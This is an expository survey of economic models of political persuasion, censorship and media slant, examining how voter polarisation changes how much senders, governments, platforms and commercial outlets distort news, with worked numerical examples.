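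Molavi and Gitmez give two examples of rulers who used the credibility of critics. After protests and riots in the Kazakh town of Zhanaozen in December 2011, the government invited six well-known bloggers, most of whom described themselves as independent, to visit for two days. The bloggers reassured readers that rumours of morgues full of corpses were unfounded, which state broadcasters had failed to do. In early 2012, Vladimir Putin's government used the liberal radio station Echo of Moscow to publicise a large pro-government demonstration. Both episodes fit the idea that praise is more persuasive from an outlet that usually criticises, but they don't show that either ruler tolerated critics because the public was divided.

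### Smooth electorates with one peak or one dip

Voters in real electorates rarely fall at just two points. Molavi and Gitmez solve the problem for smooth virtual densities that are either single-peaked, which they call monolithic, or single-dipped, which they call divided.

If the density has one peak, the curve H is S-shaped: it rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The string leaves the origin in a straight line and touches the curve at one point, μ̂, where the line is tangent to it:

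h(μ̂) = H(μ̂)/μ̂

When q is below μ̂, the sender produces the beliefs 0 and μ̂. Bad news is then always true, and good news is sometimes false, with g = 1 and:

s = q(1 − μ̂) / [(1 − q)μ̂]

As in the basic model, the sender lets bad news lower μ sharply, because few voters would support A at low beliefs anyway, and the lower μ is after bad news, the more often the sender can send good news. If q is already above μ̂, the sender does best by revealing nothing.

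If the density has one dip, many voters have thresholds near 0 and many have thresholds near 1. The curve rises steeply at both ends and is flat in the middle. The string now follows the curve up to a point μ̂ and then runs straight to the top right-hand corner, and the tangency condition is:

h(μ̂) = [1 − H(μ̂)] / (1 − μ̂)

When q is above μ̂, the sender produces the beliefs μ̂ and 1. Good news is now always true, so s = 0. Bad news is sometimes false, because the sender praises a good A only part of the time:

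g = (q − μ̂) / [q(1 − μ̂)]

This resembles the two-camp rule, except that good news there was false 27% of the time. The difference comes from the sceptics' thresholds. In a single-dipped electorate, the density keeps rising towards a threshold of 1, so each further gain in credibility wins more voters than the last, and the sender makes good news completely credible. In the two-camp electorate, no voter has a threshold above 0.73, so credibility beyond that wins no more voters. Two separate camps are neither single-peaked nor single-dipped, so Molavi and Gitmez's results do not cover them.

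### Why more dispersion means less manipulation

To compare electorates, Molavi and Gitmez define a new measure of dispersion. They start with a single-peaked density and apply the same increasing, convex function to its height at every point, choosing the function so that the total is still one. A convex function exaggerates differences in height, so the peak becomes higher and the tails thinner, and they call the new density less dispersed than the original. For single-dipped densities, the same operation raises the two ends and deepens the dip, so the new density is more dispersed. Normal distributions with the same mean, cut off at 0 and 1, can all be ranked this way.

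They measure manipulation by s in single-peaked electorates and by 1 − g in single-dipped ones. They prove in two theorems that, within each kind of electorate, more dispersion never increases manipulation.

The proof of the first theorem starts from the tangency condition. H(μ̂)/μ̂ is the average density of voters between 0 and μ̂, so at the best target the density at μ̂ equals this average. Applying a convex function to the density makes the electorate less dispersed. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the new average density below μ̂ is at least as large as the new density at μ̂. Raising the target slightly would therefore add too few voters to make up for sending good news less often. The old target is, if anything, too high, so the sender lowers it, which means more slant.

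If most voters have similar thresholds, a message just strong enough to pass the typical threshold wins almost everyone. The same message fails to persuade many of them when thresholds are scattered, so the sender has to be more truthful to win them.

For single-dipped electorates, the argument applies to the voters above μ̂. At the best μ̂, the density there equals the average density above it. Greater dispersion makes that average at least as large as the density at μ̂, so the sender lowers μ̂. This makes bad news more damaging and lets the sender send good news more often when A is good. As in the two-camp example, firmer supporters tolerate worse news, and having more strong sceptics makes reliable praise more valuable.

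Molavi and Gitmez illustrate both theorems with symmetric densities proportional to [t(1 − t)]ᵏ, for a sender with q = 0.4. The density has a peak when k is positive, is flat when k = 0, and has a dip when k is negative. The table gives the best rule for six values of k, in order of increasing dispersion. The median threshold is 0.5 in every row.

| Electorate | k | g | s | Support with no message | Support with the best rule |
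|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight peak | 10 | 1 | 0.36 | 17% | 57% |
| Broad peak | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 35% | 45% |
| Almost flat, slight peak | just above 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 40% | 40% |
| Almost flat, slight dip | just below 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Dip | −0.5 | 0.72 | 0 | 44% | 47% |
| Deep dip | −0.8 | 0.84 | 0 | 47% | 56% |

The slant falls across the first three rows, and the sender praises a good A increasingly often across the last three, as the theorems predict.

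The sender's benefit from the message follows a different pattern. The message adds 40 points in the tightest electorate, almost nothing in the nearly flat ones, and 9 points in the most divided. Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin (2025), in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies*, conclude that propaganda is less effective in diverse societies, so a regime there must rely more on repression and can gain by reducing diversity. The top half of the table is consistent with this. In the bottom half, the message becomes more useful as voters disperse further, so a regime that had already divided its citizens deeply would have less reason to reunite them.

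### Where the result stops

The two theorems cannot be combined into one. The electorate hardly changes between the third and fourth rows of the table, yet the sender switches from sending false good news 17% of the time when A is bad to sending false bad news 38% of the time when A is good. By the sender's estimate, the share of wrong messages rises from 10% to 15%. Neither rule is a noisier version of the other, so neither is more informative in the usual sense. Molavi and Gitmez acknowledge that manipulation is hard to compare between divided and monolithic societies. Their result therefore doesn't establish that divided societies get more truthful news.

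The measure of dispersion also requires much more than a wider spread of priors. In the previous section, three equal groups with priors of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 moved apart to 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70. For a sender with q = 0.4, the best rule in the first electorate is g = 1 and s = 0.54, the largest slant at which the most doubtful group still follows a favourable message. It yields an expected vote share of 72%. In the second electorate, the best rule is g = 0.8 and s = 0.53, which yields 55%. A sender could reproduce the second rule from the first by randomly turning a fifth of the favourable messages into unfavourable ones and 22% of the unfavourable messages into favourable ones. So the wider spread here led the sender to give voters less information.

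This happens because the sender gives up on the doubters. At a prior of 0.35, they were close enough to the other groups to justify a more credible message, but at 0.10 they are too hard to persuade, so the sender designs the message for the other two groups. Replacing each group's single prior with a narrow spread of priors around it would change these figures only slightly, so the exception does not depend on having just three priors.

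Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, identify exactly which changes make a sender at least as informative as before when there are two states, whatever its prior and however much it can find out. Roughly, wherever the old support curve lay on or below the straight line between two of its points, the new curve must lie on or below the line between its points at the same two values of μ. The three-group example fails this test because the first electorate's curve stays below the line from μ = 0 to μ = 0.55, while in the second electorate the strong supporters lift the curve above the corresponding line at μ = 0.22. With more than two states, Curello and Sinander extend Molavi and Gitmez's result to all priors, but they find that such comparisons generally need demanding conditions on the curve.

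Differences in how favourable the average voter is to A can easily hide the effect of dispersion. Voters who start out more favourable to A tolerate more slant, so a government that becomes more popular can slant more even if its citizens disagree as much as ever. Gitmez and Sonin study two ways a dictator can use force to raise the slant that citizens tolerate. One is to punish opponents, which lowers the belief citizens require before they will support the regime. If a penalty reduces that belief from 0.50 to 0.45 for people with a prior of 0.4, the largest slant they tolerate rises from 0.67 to 0.81. The other is a purge. In their model, a secret police force labels each citizen a sceptic or a supporter, with some errors, and the dictator removes the supposed sceptics. Those who remain think better of the regime on average, so the dictator slants the news more. A purge can also make opinion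 more uniform, so where uniform opinion and heavy propaganda occur together, repression may have caused both.

### How much commitment the result needs

All of these rules assume that the sender can commit to them. Molavi and Gitmez compare the rule to an editorial line and treat the result as a best case for the ruler. They also appeal to *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022), which studies a sender that can secretly change its rule as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same.

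Whether such a sender cheats depends on how much it values success in each state. Lin and Liu describe a dealer whose cars are good 30% of the time and who promises to pass all the good ones and 3/7 of the bad ones, for a pass rate of 60%. If the dealer would rather keep the good cars, it can fail them all and pass an equal number of additional bad ones, which leaves the pass rate at 60%. Buyers foresee this and buy nothing. A school that gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one has the opposite incentive, so it keeps to its promised grading rule. Lin and Liu prove that any rule is credible for a sender who, like the one in Molavi and Gitmez's model, values a vote equally in both states. But a government that needs votes most when it has performed badly, perhaps because losing office would expose it to prosecution, has an incentive more like the dealer's.

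Gitmez and Sonin model voters who disagree and a sender who can sometimes overwrite the message. If s is the best slant under full commitment and z is the probability of overwriting, the announced slant is (s − z)/(1 − z), or zero if that is negative, and voters face a slant equal to the larger of s and z. In the table, the sender facing the tight peak can therefore overwrite up to 36% of messages without changing the slant voters face, while the one facing the broad peak can overwrite only 22%. If both can overwrite 40%, both electorates face a slant of 0.4, so dispersion no longer affects the slant.

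The two-camp rule is even more fragile. It needs a slant of 0.1, and a sender who can overwrite more than 10% of messages will praise a bad A more often than that, so it can't reach 61%. With a single prior of 0.4, the sender could overwrite up to two-thirds of messages before the rule failed. When voters disagree, the sender depends more on their trust that it will stick to its rule.

Disagreement is also in tension with the idea that readers check an outlet's record. In the two-camp example, the sender expects praise 22% of the time, the sceptics 16% and the supporters 28%. Molavi and Gitmez, who judge deviations by the sender's prior, note that readers with different priors would therefore notice different kinds of cheating. A sceptic who followed the outlet for years and counted 22% praise would have to conclude either that the outlet was breaking its rule or that A did well more often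 than she had thought. If she drew the second conclusion, the record that made the outlet credible would also reduce the disagreement that led the sender to adopt the rule. This problem does not arise when voters differ only in c, because they all expect the same amount of praise.

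## How do majority rule and targeted messages change the result?

A sender who only wants A to win gains nothing from votes beyond a majority. Under simple majority rule, A wins whenever the voter with the median prior votes for A, because everyone with a higher prior also votes for A. The sender can therefore design the message to persuade only the median voter.

### The median voter

If the median prior is 0.4, the sender faces the same problem as if every voter had that prior. The best rule is again g = 1 with a slant of 2/3, and a sender who shares the median prior expects A to win 80% of the time.

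For a sender who only wants to win, only the median voter's prior matters, so polarisation that leaves the median unchanged affects neither the slant nor A's chance of winning. The three-group electorates with priors of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 and of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70 both have a median of 0.40. A support-maximising sender chooses different rules for the two electorates, but a sender who only wants to win chooses a slant of 2/3 in both.

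### When the sender is unsure of the median

This result requires the sender to know the median prior of the people who will actually vote. Polls err and turnout varies, so a real sender has only an estimate. With g = 1, its chance of winning is:

[q + (1 − q)s] × probability that the median prior is at least s/(1 + s)

This is the expected-support formula from the previous section, with the distribution of the median replacing the distribution of voters. The sender again faces a trade-off between how often good news arrives and how persuasive it is. How much this trade-off matters depends on how unsure the sender is about the median.

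Uncertainty about the decisive voter would hardly matter in a national election if it came only from chance differences between individual voters. In *Public Persuasion in Elections*, Sun, Schram and Sloof (2022) draw each voter's preferences independently from a known distribution and prove that the decisive voter's position becomes almost certain as the electorate grows. With 10,000 voters whose priors are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the median prior is only about 0.005.

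Swings in turnout that affect a whole side don't average out in this way, and their effect depends on how many voters are near the median. If priors are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, a swing that moves the median past one percent of voters changes the median prior by only 0.002. If the electorate is split into two camps of almost equal size, at 0.2 and 0.6, the same swing can change which camp is larger and move the median from one to the other.

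A sender who thinks either camp is equally likely to be larger on election day has the same problem as the vote-maximising sender with two equal camps. Its best rule is again to praise a good A 40% of the time and a bad A 10% of the time, and A wins 61% of the time. Polarisation therefore does affect a sender who cares only about winning if it leaves no voters in the middle and makes the result depend on turnout.

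### Hiding the best news

So far A has been either good or bad. Governments can also be mediocre, and a sender can then choose which degrees of quality to reveal. *Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) lets quality take any value from 0 to 1. Each citizen has a threshold and supports the government if its expected quality is at least that high.

In these models, a government often does best with *upper censorship*, which reveals the exact quality if it is below a cut-off and otherwise reveals only that it is above. Hiding the best news can help because a citizen with a threshold of 0.6 needs to expect only 0.6, so telling her that quality is 0.9 gains nothing extra. If she instead gets the same message at 0.9 and at 0.3, and the two are equally likely, she expects a quality of 0.6 and supports the government both times.

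Suppose every citizen has a threshold of 0.6 and quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With full disclosure, the government has everyone's support 40% of the time. If it instead sends the same message for all qualities above 0.2, the average quality behind that message is 0.6, so the government has everyone's support 80% of the time.

In this model, the government chooses which media outlets to ban rather than writing the messages itself, and it does so before anyone knows the government's quality. Each outlet endorses the government if that quality is above the outlet's own standard and criticises it otherwise. Upper censorship means banning every outlet whose standard is above a cut-off. Citizens can then work out low quality precisely by seeing which of the remaining outlets endorse the government, but they cannot tell good quality from excellent.

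If thresholds vary, let V(m) be the share of citizens whose threshold is at most m. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that upper censorship is optimal for every distribution of quality if V is S-shaped, which it is when thresholds have a single peak. If V has any other shape, upper censorship fails for at least one distribution of quality. Let m* be the average quality above the cut-off ω*. Unless the best cut-off is 0 or 1, it satisfies:

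V(ω*) = V(m*) − V′(m*) × (m* − ω*)

The left-hand side is the support the government gets at quality ω* by revealing it. If the government instead hides ω* among the better qualities, it gets V(m*) there, but it also lowers their average and so loses some support at each of them, which the last term measures.

The published version of *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion* shows that governments censor more when citizens are easier to please. The result about variety is in an earlier version, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2019), which shows that a sender who is surer of the receivers' preferences censors more, provided that the logarithm of the density of thresholds is concave (this implies a single peak). The table applies the condition above to thresholds that are most common at 0.6 and become steadily rarer towards both ends of a range, with quality again equally likely to be anywhere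 between 0 and 1.

| Range of thresholds | Government hides exact quality above | Expected support |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.6 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.34 | 63% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.38 | 53% |

With full disclosure, expected support would be 40% in every row. As in Molavi and Gitmez's single-peaked electorates, a barely convincing message persuades fewer people when their thresholds are spread out. The government responds by revealing more of the mediocre cases, so a more varied audience learns more. This also raises the average quality of the cases it still hides.

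The calculation is the same whether the thresholds belong to many citizens or describe a sender's uncertainty about one citizen's threshold. A party that needs only the median voter would use the first row in all four electorates if it knew that her threshold was 0.6. If it had only a rough idea of her threshold, it would use one of the lower rows, so better polling would lead it to tell voters less.

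The comparison requires many outlets as well as a single peak. Kolotilin and colleagues note that, with only a few outlets to ban or permit, one can construct cases in which a more varied public gets less information.

### A divided society and one moderate outlet

Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2025), in *On Monotone Persuasion*, call a society polarised if the distribution of its citizens' thresholds has two peaks. In such a society, if the government's quality is variable enough, the government does best to ban every outlet or to permit exactly one, with a moderate standard. It bans its fiercest critics, as before, but also its most loyal supporters in the press.

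Suppose half the citizens have a threshold of 0.3 and half a threshold of 0.7, with quality again spread evenly between 0 and 1. With no outlets, everyone expects a quality of 0.5, and half the public supports the government. With a completely free press, expected support is also 50%. If the government instead permits a single outlet with a standard of 0.6, the outlet endorses it 40% of the time. An endorsement raises expected quality to 0.8 and wins everyone's support. Criticism lowers expected quality to 0.3, which is just enough to keep the citizens with the lower threshold. Expected support is therefore 70%, the most that any set of outlets can produce.

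If the government also permitted a friendly outlet with a standard of 0.3, expected support would fall to 55%. This outlet would rarely criticise the government, but when it did, supporters would know that quality was below 0.3 and would withdraw their support.

The government could reach 75% by leaving the moderate outlet free five-sixths of the time and forcing it to endorse the government the rest of the time. This again works only if the government can commit to that rate, since it would gain by secretly interfering more often.

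A two-peaked society does not always learn more as it becomes more varied. Curello and Sinander show that a change in the support curve that would lead the sender to disclose more in a single-peaked society may, in a two-peaked one, lead it to reveal some things it used to hide and hide others it used to reveal.

### Senders who don't always want the same result

The senders so far have wanted A, or the government, to win whatever the facts. Sun and colleagues study a referendum on a reform whose quality k lies between −1 and 1, and they let the sender have its own threshold. For example, an industry group might favour a new tax if it would work well and oppose it otherwise, but still be easier to convince than most voters.

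Sun and colleagues prove that in a large enough election, such a sender reveals the reform's exact quality only when it lies between a lower level a and an upper level b. Voters otherwise learn only that the quality is below a or that it is above b.

The sender's own threshold lies inside the revealed range. If the reform's quality is exactly at that threshold, the sender is indifferent between the two results and has no reason to mislead anyone. At higher qualities, it wants the reform to pass even if the decisive voter has doubts, so it lumps good reforms with excellent ones to raise her expectations. At low qualities, it wants the reform to fail even if she would have accepted it, so it lumps bad reforms with terrible ones to make her more likely to refuse. A sender that wants the reform at every quality has no reason to lower her expectations, so it lumps together only high qualities,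 as in upper censorship.

Even a planner who wants the best average result for voters would hide some information. Take three voters with thresholds of −0.1, 0 and 0.7. If they know the reform's quality, k, the reform passes whenever k is above 0, because the middle voter then supports it. But the average threshold is 0.2, so when k is between 0 and 0.2, the third voter loses more from the reform than the other two gain. If k is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the planner can stop the reform from passing in that range by announcing only whether k is above 0.2. When it isn't, the middle voter expects k to be −0.4 on average and votes no.

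Competition between media outlets can therefore make voters worse off. When two outlets want opposite results, competition can force them to reveal all the facts, and the reform then passes whenever the middle voter wants it. Sun, Schram and Sloof (2024) conclude in *Publicly Persuading Voters*, the later version of their paper, that in large elections this harm is negligible only if the interests of the average voter and the decisive voter coincide. Neither version defines polarisation. The harm depends on the gap between those two voters' interests, and a symmetrical split into two camps need not create one.

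### When a majority loses

In the basic model, a sender who only needs the median voter leaves her exactly as well off as she would be without a message. Other voters gain or lose according to their priors. With a median of 0.4, B would win if the sender stayed silent. With a slant of 2/3, A wins whenever it is good and two-thirds of the time when it is bad. For a voter with prior p, the message changes the chance that the better candidate wins by:

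p − (1 − p) × 2/3

A voter with a prior of p = 0.4 expects the message to leave that chance unchanged. A voter with a prior of 0.1 expects the message to lower it by 50 percentage points, and one with a prior of 0.7 expects the message to raise it by 50. By the voters' own estimates, those with priors below the median lose and those with priors above it gain, so no more than half can lose. Polarisation makes these expected gains and losses larger.

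Alonso and Câmara show in *Persuading Voters* that under simple majority rule a sender can make a majority strictly worse off by winning over a different majority with each message. Suppose three regions of equal size vote on a project from which one region will lose 3 and the other two will gain 1 each. Nobody knows which region will lose, so each expects a loss of 1/3 and all three would vote no. If the government investigates and truthfully announces which region will lose, the other two vote yes. The project then always passes, so before the announcement every region would have preferred not to hear it.

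The government won in this example without lying or slanting its message. This worked because the regions disagree about the project even when they know all the facts, and only two of them need to approve it. Under a unanimity rule, the government could not pass the project with any message, since the three regions together lose 1 whatever happens.

Alonso and Câmara use this to explain why a majority of voters may prefer a rule that requires more than a simple majority. Suppose A needs three-quarters of the vote, and priors are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.7. The sender must then persuade the voter a quarter of the way up the distribution, whose prior is 0.25, so the largest slant it can use is 1/3 instead of 2/3. A's chance of winning falls from 80% to 60%. By the median voter's estimate, the better candidate wins 80% of the time instead of 60%.

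Under this rule, a wider spread of opinion forces this sender to be more truthful if the median prior stays at 0.4, even when the sender knows every voter's prior. If priors ran only from 0.3 to 0.5, the voter a quarter of the way up that range would have a prior of 0.35, the slant would be 0.54 and A would win 72% of the time.

Alonso and Câmara assume that the politician knows all the voters' preferences. A politician who was unsure which groups would form a majority would find it harder to design a message for each one.

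### A separate message for each voter

A social media platform, unlike a newspaper, can show each user something different. In the model of Gradwohl and colleagues, A and B are equally likely to be the better choice, and each voter has a private tip about which one is better. The platform chooses one messaging rule for all voters but draws each voter's message separately.

In their example, the tips are right 55% of the time and the platform praises a bad A with probability 0.7. If the platform sent everyone the same message, a bad A would lose 30% of the time. If it draws a message separately for each voter, 70% of voters see praise whenever A is bad. Praise persuades them whatever their tip was, and the platform needs only half of voters to see it, so A always wins. With the best public message, which has a slant of 0.82, A would win 91% of the time.

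The platform can get the same result with a rule that leans against A. In an example from Gradwohl and colleagues, the platform criticises a good A 47% of the time and praises a bad A 43% of the time. As with the two-camp rule, criticism is so common that it doesn't put off voters whose tip favoured A, and praise is just convincing enough to win over the others. Only people who get both an unfavourable tip and an unfavourable message vote for B, and they make up just 31% of voters even when A is bad.

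As voters become better informed, messaging rules that lean towards A stop working first. Suppose the tips are right 70% of the time. A voter whose tip favoured B puts the odds that A is good at 3/7. If the platform always praises a good A, she will believe the praise only if the platform praises a bad A to at most 43% of voters, which isn't a majority. If the platform instead sends messages that are right 70% of the time in either direction, a voter whose tip and message disagree is exactly indifferent, and by assumption she votes for A. When A is bad, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of voters receive both an unfavourable tip and an unfavourable message, so A wins with 51%.

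For accuracies between 2/3 and about 0.707, every rule that makes A certain to win is either unslanted or slanted against A, so an observer who looked only for slant in A's favour would miss this manipulation. Above 0.707, no rule makes A certain to win.

The limit rises if the platform knows which way each voter's tip points. It can then send nothing to voters who already favour A and praise A only to the rest, which lets it win even when tips are correct as much as 75% of the time.

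Gradwohl and colleagues vary how well informed voters are and don't model polarisation. The two are easy to confuse because more accurate tips also push voters' beliefs further apart. Voters' priors are 0.45 and 0.55 when tips are 55% accurate, and 0.3 and 0.7 when tips are 70% accurate. These differences limit the platform because they contain information about A, since most voters have the right tip. Voters whose beliefs were equally far apart but contained no information about A would not be protected in the same way.

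Suppose the platform must use one rule for all voters, and the better-informed voters' accuracy is between 2/3 and 0.707. The platform can then sometimes win when nearly everyone is well informed or nearly everyone is poorly informed, but not when there are many of each.

### Fake messages among real ones

In Denter and Ginzburg's *Troll Farms*, the sender hides its messages among genuine ones and can send a different mix to each type of voter. Polarisation, which in this model means that more voters are far from indifference, can weaken the manipulation. Denter and Ginzburg also find that troll farms do more damage when voters are otherwise well informed.

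A simplified case shows both effects. Suppose genuine messages are right 80% of the time and the trolls are active only when A is bad. Without the trolls, 80% of voters would see praise of A when A is good, and 20% would when A is bad. Voters with a prior of 0.5 follow praise as long as it is no more common when A is bad than when A is good, so the trolls can raise the 20% to 80%. Voters believe fake praise because real praise is usually reliable, so if genuine messages were right only 60% of the time, the trolls would have to stop at 60%.

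When the electorate is split into equal camps with priors of 0.25 and 0.75 that A is good, a bad A gets 63% of the vote instead of 80%. The sceptics believe praise only if it is at least three times as likely for a good A as for a bad one, so a bad A can show praise to at most 27% of them before they stop believing it. With enough fake praise, the supporters attribute a lack of praise to bad luck and discount criticism, so they all vote for a bad A. With priors of 0.15 and 0.85, voters' views are so extreme that neither the trolls' messages nor genuine ones change their votes.

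### Telling opposite camps different truths

Some voters want opposite things from a candidate, and no amount of shared information will make them agree. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) studies a challenger who runs against a familiar status quo and whose policy voters don't know. Of the divided voters, one group wants policy to move left of the status quo and the other wants it to move right. The challenger can withhold facts but cannot lie, and doesn't need to commit in advance to a rule for what to reveal.

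Suppose the challenger has one of six equally likely programmes, three of them left-wing and three right-wing. Left-wing voters make up 45% of the electorate, right-wing voters another 45%, and the remaining 10% always prefer the status quo. A left-wing or right-wing voter gains 1 from a programme on her side and loses 3 from one on the other side. To support the challenger, she must think it at least 75% likely that the programme is on her side. A public message can convince one camp of this but not both at once, so the challenger cannot get more than 45% of the vote.

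With targeted advertisements, the challenger can tell the left that its programme is either one of the three left-wing ones or a particular right-wing one. It can tell the right that the programme is either one of the three right-wing ones or a particular left-wing one. Each camp then thinks it 75% likely that the challenger is on its side. One time in three, the challenger has one of these two particular programmes, so it can truthfully send both advertisements and wins with 90% of the vote.

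Targeting fails if everyone can see both advertisements. Only the two exceptional programmes fit both descriptions, so each camp sees a 50% chance that the challenger is on its side, and both vote for the status quo. Titova concludes that making all political advertisements public would help voters reach the right decision.

Polarisation therefore has opposite effects in these two models of targeting. In *Troll Farms*, it moves voters far from indifference, which makes them hard for anyone to persuade. In Titova's model, it means voters want opposite policies, so they are hard to win over with the same public message and private messages become more valuable. A law that forced platforms to publish every advertisement would address private messages. It would do less about fake accounts, because their messages are already public but look genuine.

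### Choosing the distribution of opinion

All these senders take voters' starting opinions as given. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) studies elites that can choose the distribution of opinion itself but still need a majority to carry out a policy. In the past, elites could shape mass preferences only through imprecise tools such as schools and mass media. Kunievsky argues that AI makes such persuasion much cheaper and more precise. In his model, an elite pays a cost to shift public preferences, taking into account the majorities it will need later.

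A single elite's best intervention tends to push society towards polarisation, which here means an even split over policy. An elite that may want a different policy next year has a reason to avoid a large majority for this year's. Reversing a policy that 70% of people support means changing the minds of about a fifth of the population, compared with about 1% if 51% support it. Cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards an even split.

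When two rival elites alternate in power, the one in office has a further motive, which is to make its rival's task harder. An even split would be as convenient for the rival as for itself, so it may prefer to leave behind a large majority that is hard to overturn. Kunievsky finds that better persuasion technology can therefore increase or reduce polarisation, depending on which motive is stronger.

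An even split is a narrower idea than the polarisation in most of the models above. A society divided 51 to 49 over a question few people care about would count as polarised here, although nearly everyone in it might be close to indifferent. The persuasion also differs, because Kunievsky's elites pay to change what people want, whereas voters in the other models keep their preferences and discount a message according to what they know about its sender.

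## When does polarisation make news outlets more slanted?

Unlike the senders discussed so far, who slant the news to influence votes, a commercial outlet wants an audience. It earns money when people watch, however they then vote, so it need not keep its slant low enough to convince doubters. Bernhardt, Krasa and Polborn (2008), in *Political polarization and the electoral effects of media bias*, find that polarisation makes slanted news more profitable for such an outlet. Their working version (2006) sets out the audience model in full. In Molavi and Gitmez's model, by contrast, more dispersion never leads a single persuader to manipulate more, provided the electorate keeps its single peak or single dip.

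### Selling congenial news

Two outlets compete for listeners before an election between a left-wing candidate, L, and a right-wing candidate, R. Each voter has a position θ on a line, negative for the left and positive for the right. The candidates also differ in qualities that everyone values, such as integrity. The outlets know all the good and bad news about both candidates, and each announces in advance which kinds it will report. An outlet can leave facts out but cannot invent them.

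Net news for each candidate, R or L, is the good news about that candidate plus the bad news about the other. Before the campaign, voters expect the same amount of net news, z̄, for each candidate.

Since one vote almost never decides an election, people in this model follow the news because they enjoy it. They like big stories, and they like stories that favour their own side. A voter at position θ listens for a time:

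t = γ + β(s_R + s_L) + αθ(s_R − s_L)

Here s_R and s_L are the amounts of net news for each candidate that she expects the outlet to report. The parameter γ is her enjoyment of everything else on the programme, β is her taste for big stories, and α is her taste for congenial ones.

A balanced outlet reports everything, so the last term cancels and every voter gets γ + 2βz̄ from listening. An outlet that slants to the right reports only the news that helps R, and a voter at θ gets γ + (β + αθ)z̄ from listening to it. She prefers the slanted outlet if θ is greater than β/α. Bernhardt and colleagues call voters within β/α of the centre moderates and those further out partisans.

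They also find that an outlet that slants at all slants fully, provided the number of voters doesn't fall too quickly near the centre. If an outlet slants right even mildly while its rival stays balanced, it keeps only the partisans beyond β/α. Those partisans would all like more slant, so the outlet drops everything that helps L.

### When balance stops paying

The market then has three possible patterns. If the taste for congenial news is weak, both outlets can be balanced. If it is moderate, exactly one outlet slants. If it is strong, both slant, in opposite directions.

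Suppose γ, β and z̄ are all 1 and α is 2. Every voter then listens to a balanced outlet for 3 units of time, while a voter at θ listens to a right-slanted outlet for 2 + 2θ units. Partisans are voters with θ above 0.5 or below −0.5. The table gives an outlet's average listening time per voter, across the whole electorate, when voters are spread evenly over each of three ranges.

| Voters lie between | Both balanced | Slanted, rival balanced | Balanced, rival slanted | Both slanted | Outcome |
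|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 1.50 | Both can stay balanced |
| −1.75 and 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.93 | 1.88 | One slants |
| −2 and 2 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.88 | 2.00 | Both slant |

In the narrowest electorate, an outlet that slanted its news would exchange an audience of half the voters for a partisan audience of a quarter, and the partisans would not listen long enough to make up for the loss. In the widest electorate, partisans are more numerous and more extreme, so an outlet gains by slanting.

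In the middle row, one outlet's slant gives the other a reason to stay balanced. When the first outlet abandons the moderates, its rival's audience grows from 50% of voters to 64%, and it would lose many of them by slanting too. (In the top row, one slanted outlet could also survive beside a balanced one. If voters who see no difference between two balanced outlets all stay with the established one, the slanted outlet has nothing to gain by reforming.)

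Bernhardt and colleagues define polarisation for electorates that are symmetrical around the centre. One electorate is more polarised than another if, for every position left of centre, it has at least as many voters further left, and strictly more for some position among the partisans. By symmetry, the same holds on the right. This is nearly the condition that Ginzburg uses for a message of fixed slant, and Bernhardt and colleagues applied it to political polarisation well before he did.

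They prove that polarisation lowers both levels of α at which the pattern changes. At the lower one, an outlet earns the same whether it stays balanced or starts to slant:

½ × (γ + 2βz̄) = (share of voters beyond β/α) × [γ + (β + α × their average position) × z̄]

Polarisation makes the right-hand side larger, because there are more partisans and their average position is further out. The left-hand side stays the same, because everyone listens to a balanced outlet for the same amount of time. A weaker taste for congenial news is therefore enough to make slanting worthwhile. In the example, where that taste is fixed, the first outlet starts to slant once voters spread beyond about 1.72 on either side of the centre, and the second starts at about 1.82.

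### How careful voters elect the wrong candidate

Voters in this model know exactly what their outlet leaves out and allow for it, but they can still elect the worse candidate. A voter's payoff from a winner is the winner's quality times a weight κ, minus the squared distance between the voter's position and the winner's. The difference in quality between candidates L and R equals the difference in their net news.

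Let κ be 1, and put R at 0.5 and L at −0.5. The true net news is 3 for L and 2 for R, while voters expected 1 for each. On election day the median voter turns out to be at 0.3. She is 0.2 from R and 0.8 from L, so R's policies are worth 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.6 more to her. L's better record is worth 1, so with all the facts she would choose L. The same is true of every voter to the left of:

κ(z_L − z_R)/(4x_R) = 1 × (3 − 2)/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5

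where z_L and z_R are the true amounts of net news and x_R is R's position.

If both outlets slant, the median voter listens to the one on the right. She hears the 2 units of news that help R and assumes that L has the usual 1. R seems better to her by 1 on quality and by 0.6 on policy, so she and everyone else to the right of centre vote for R. Voters to the left of centre hear L's 3 units, assume 1 for R, and vote for L. The median voter is right of centre, so R wins. The same mistake happens wherever the median falls between 0 and 0.5.

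The voter can't work out what is missing. In an earlier example, a newsroom suppressed a damaging story two times in three, so its silence carried some information. This outlet leaves out all the news that helps L, whether there is a little or a lot, so she learns nothing from its silence. Voters' errors also don't cancel out across the electorate, because everyone who listens to the same outlet makes the same error.

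If the outlets had been balanced, L would have won. With the same median voter and the same facts, the electorate between −1 and 1 can elect L, while the one between −2 and 2 elects R. Polarisation around the median made no difference for a sender who only wants to win and knows the median, but here it changes the winner because it changes what the median voter hears. In the middle row of the table, a balanced outlet survives, the voter at 0.3 listens to it, and L wins.

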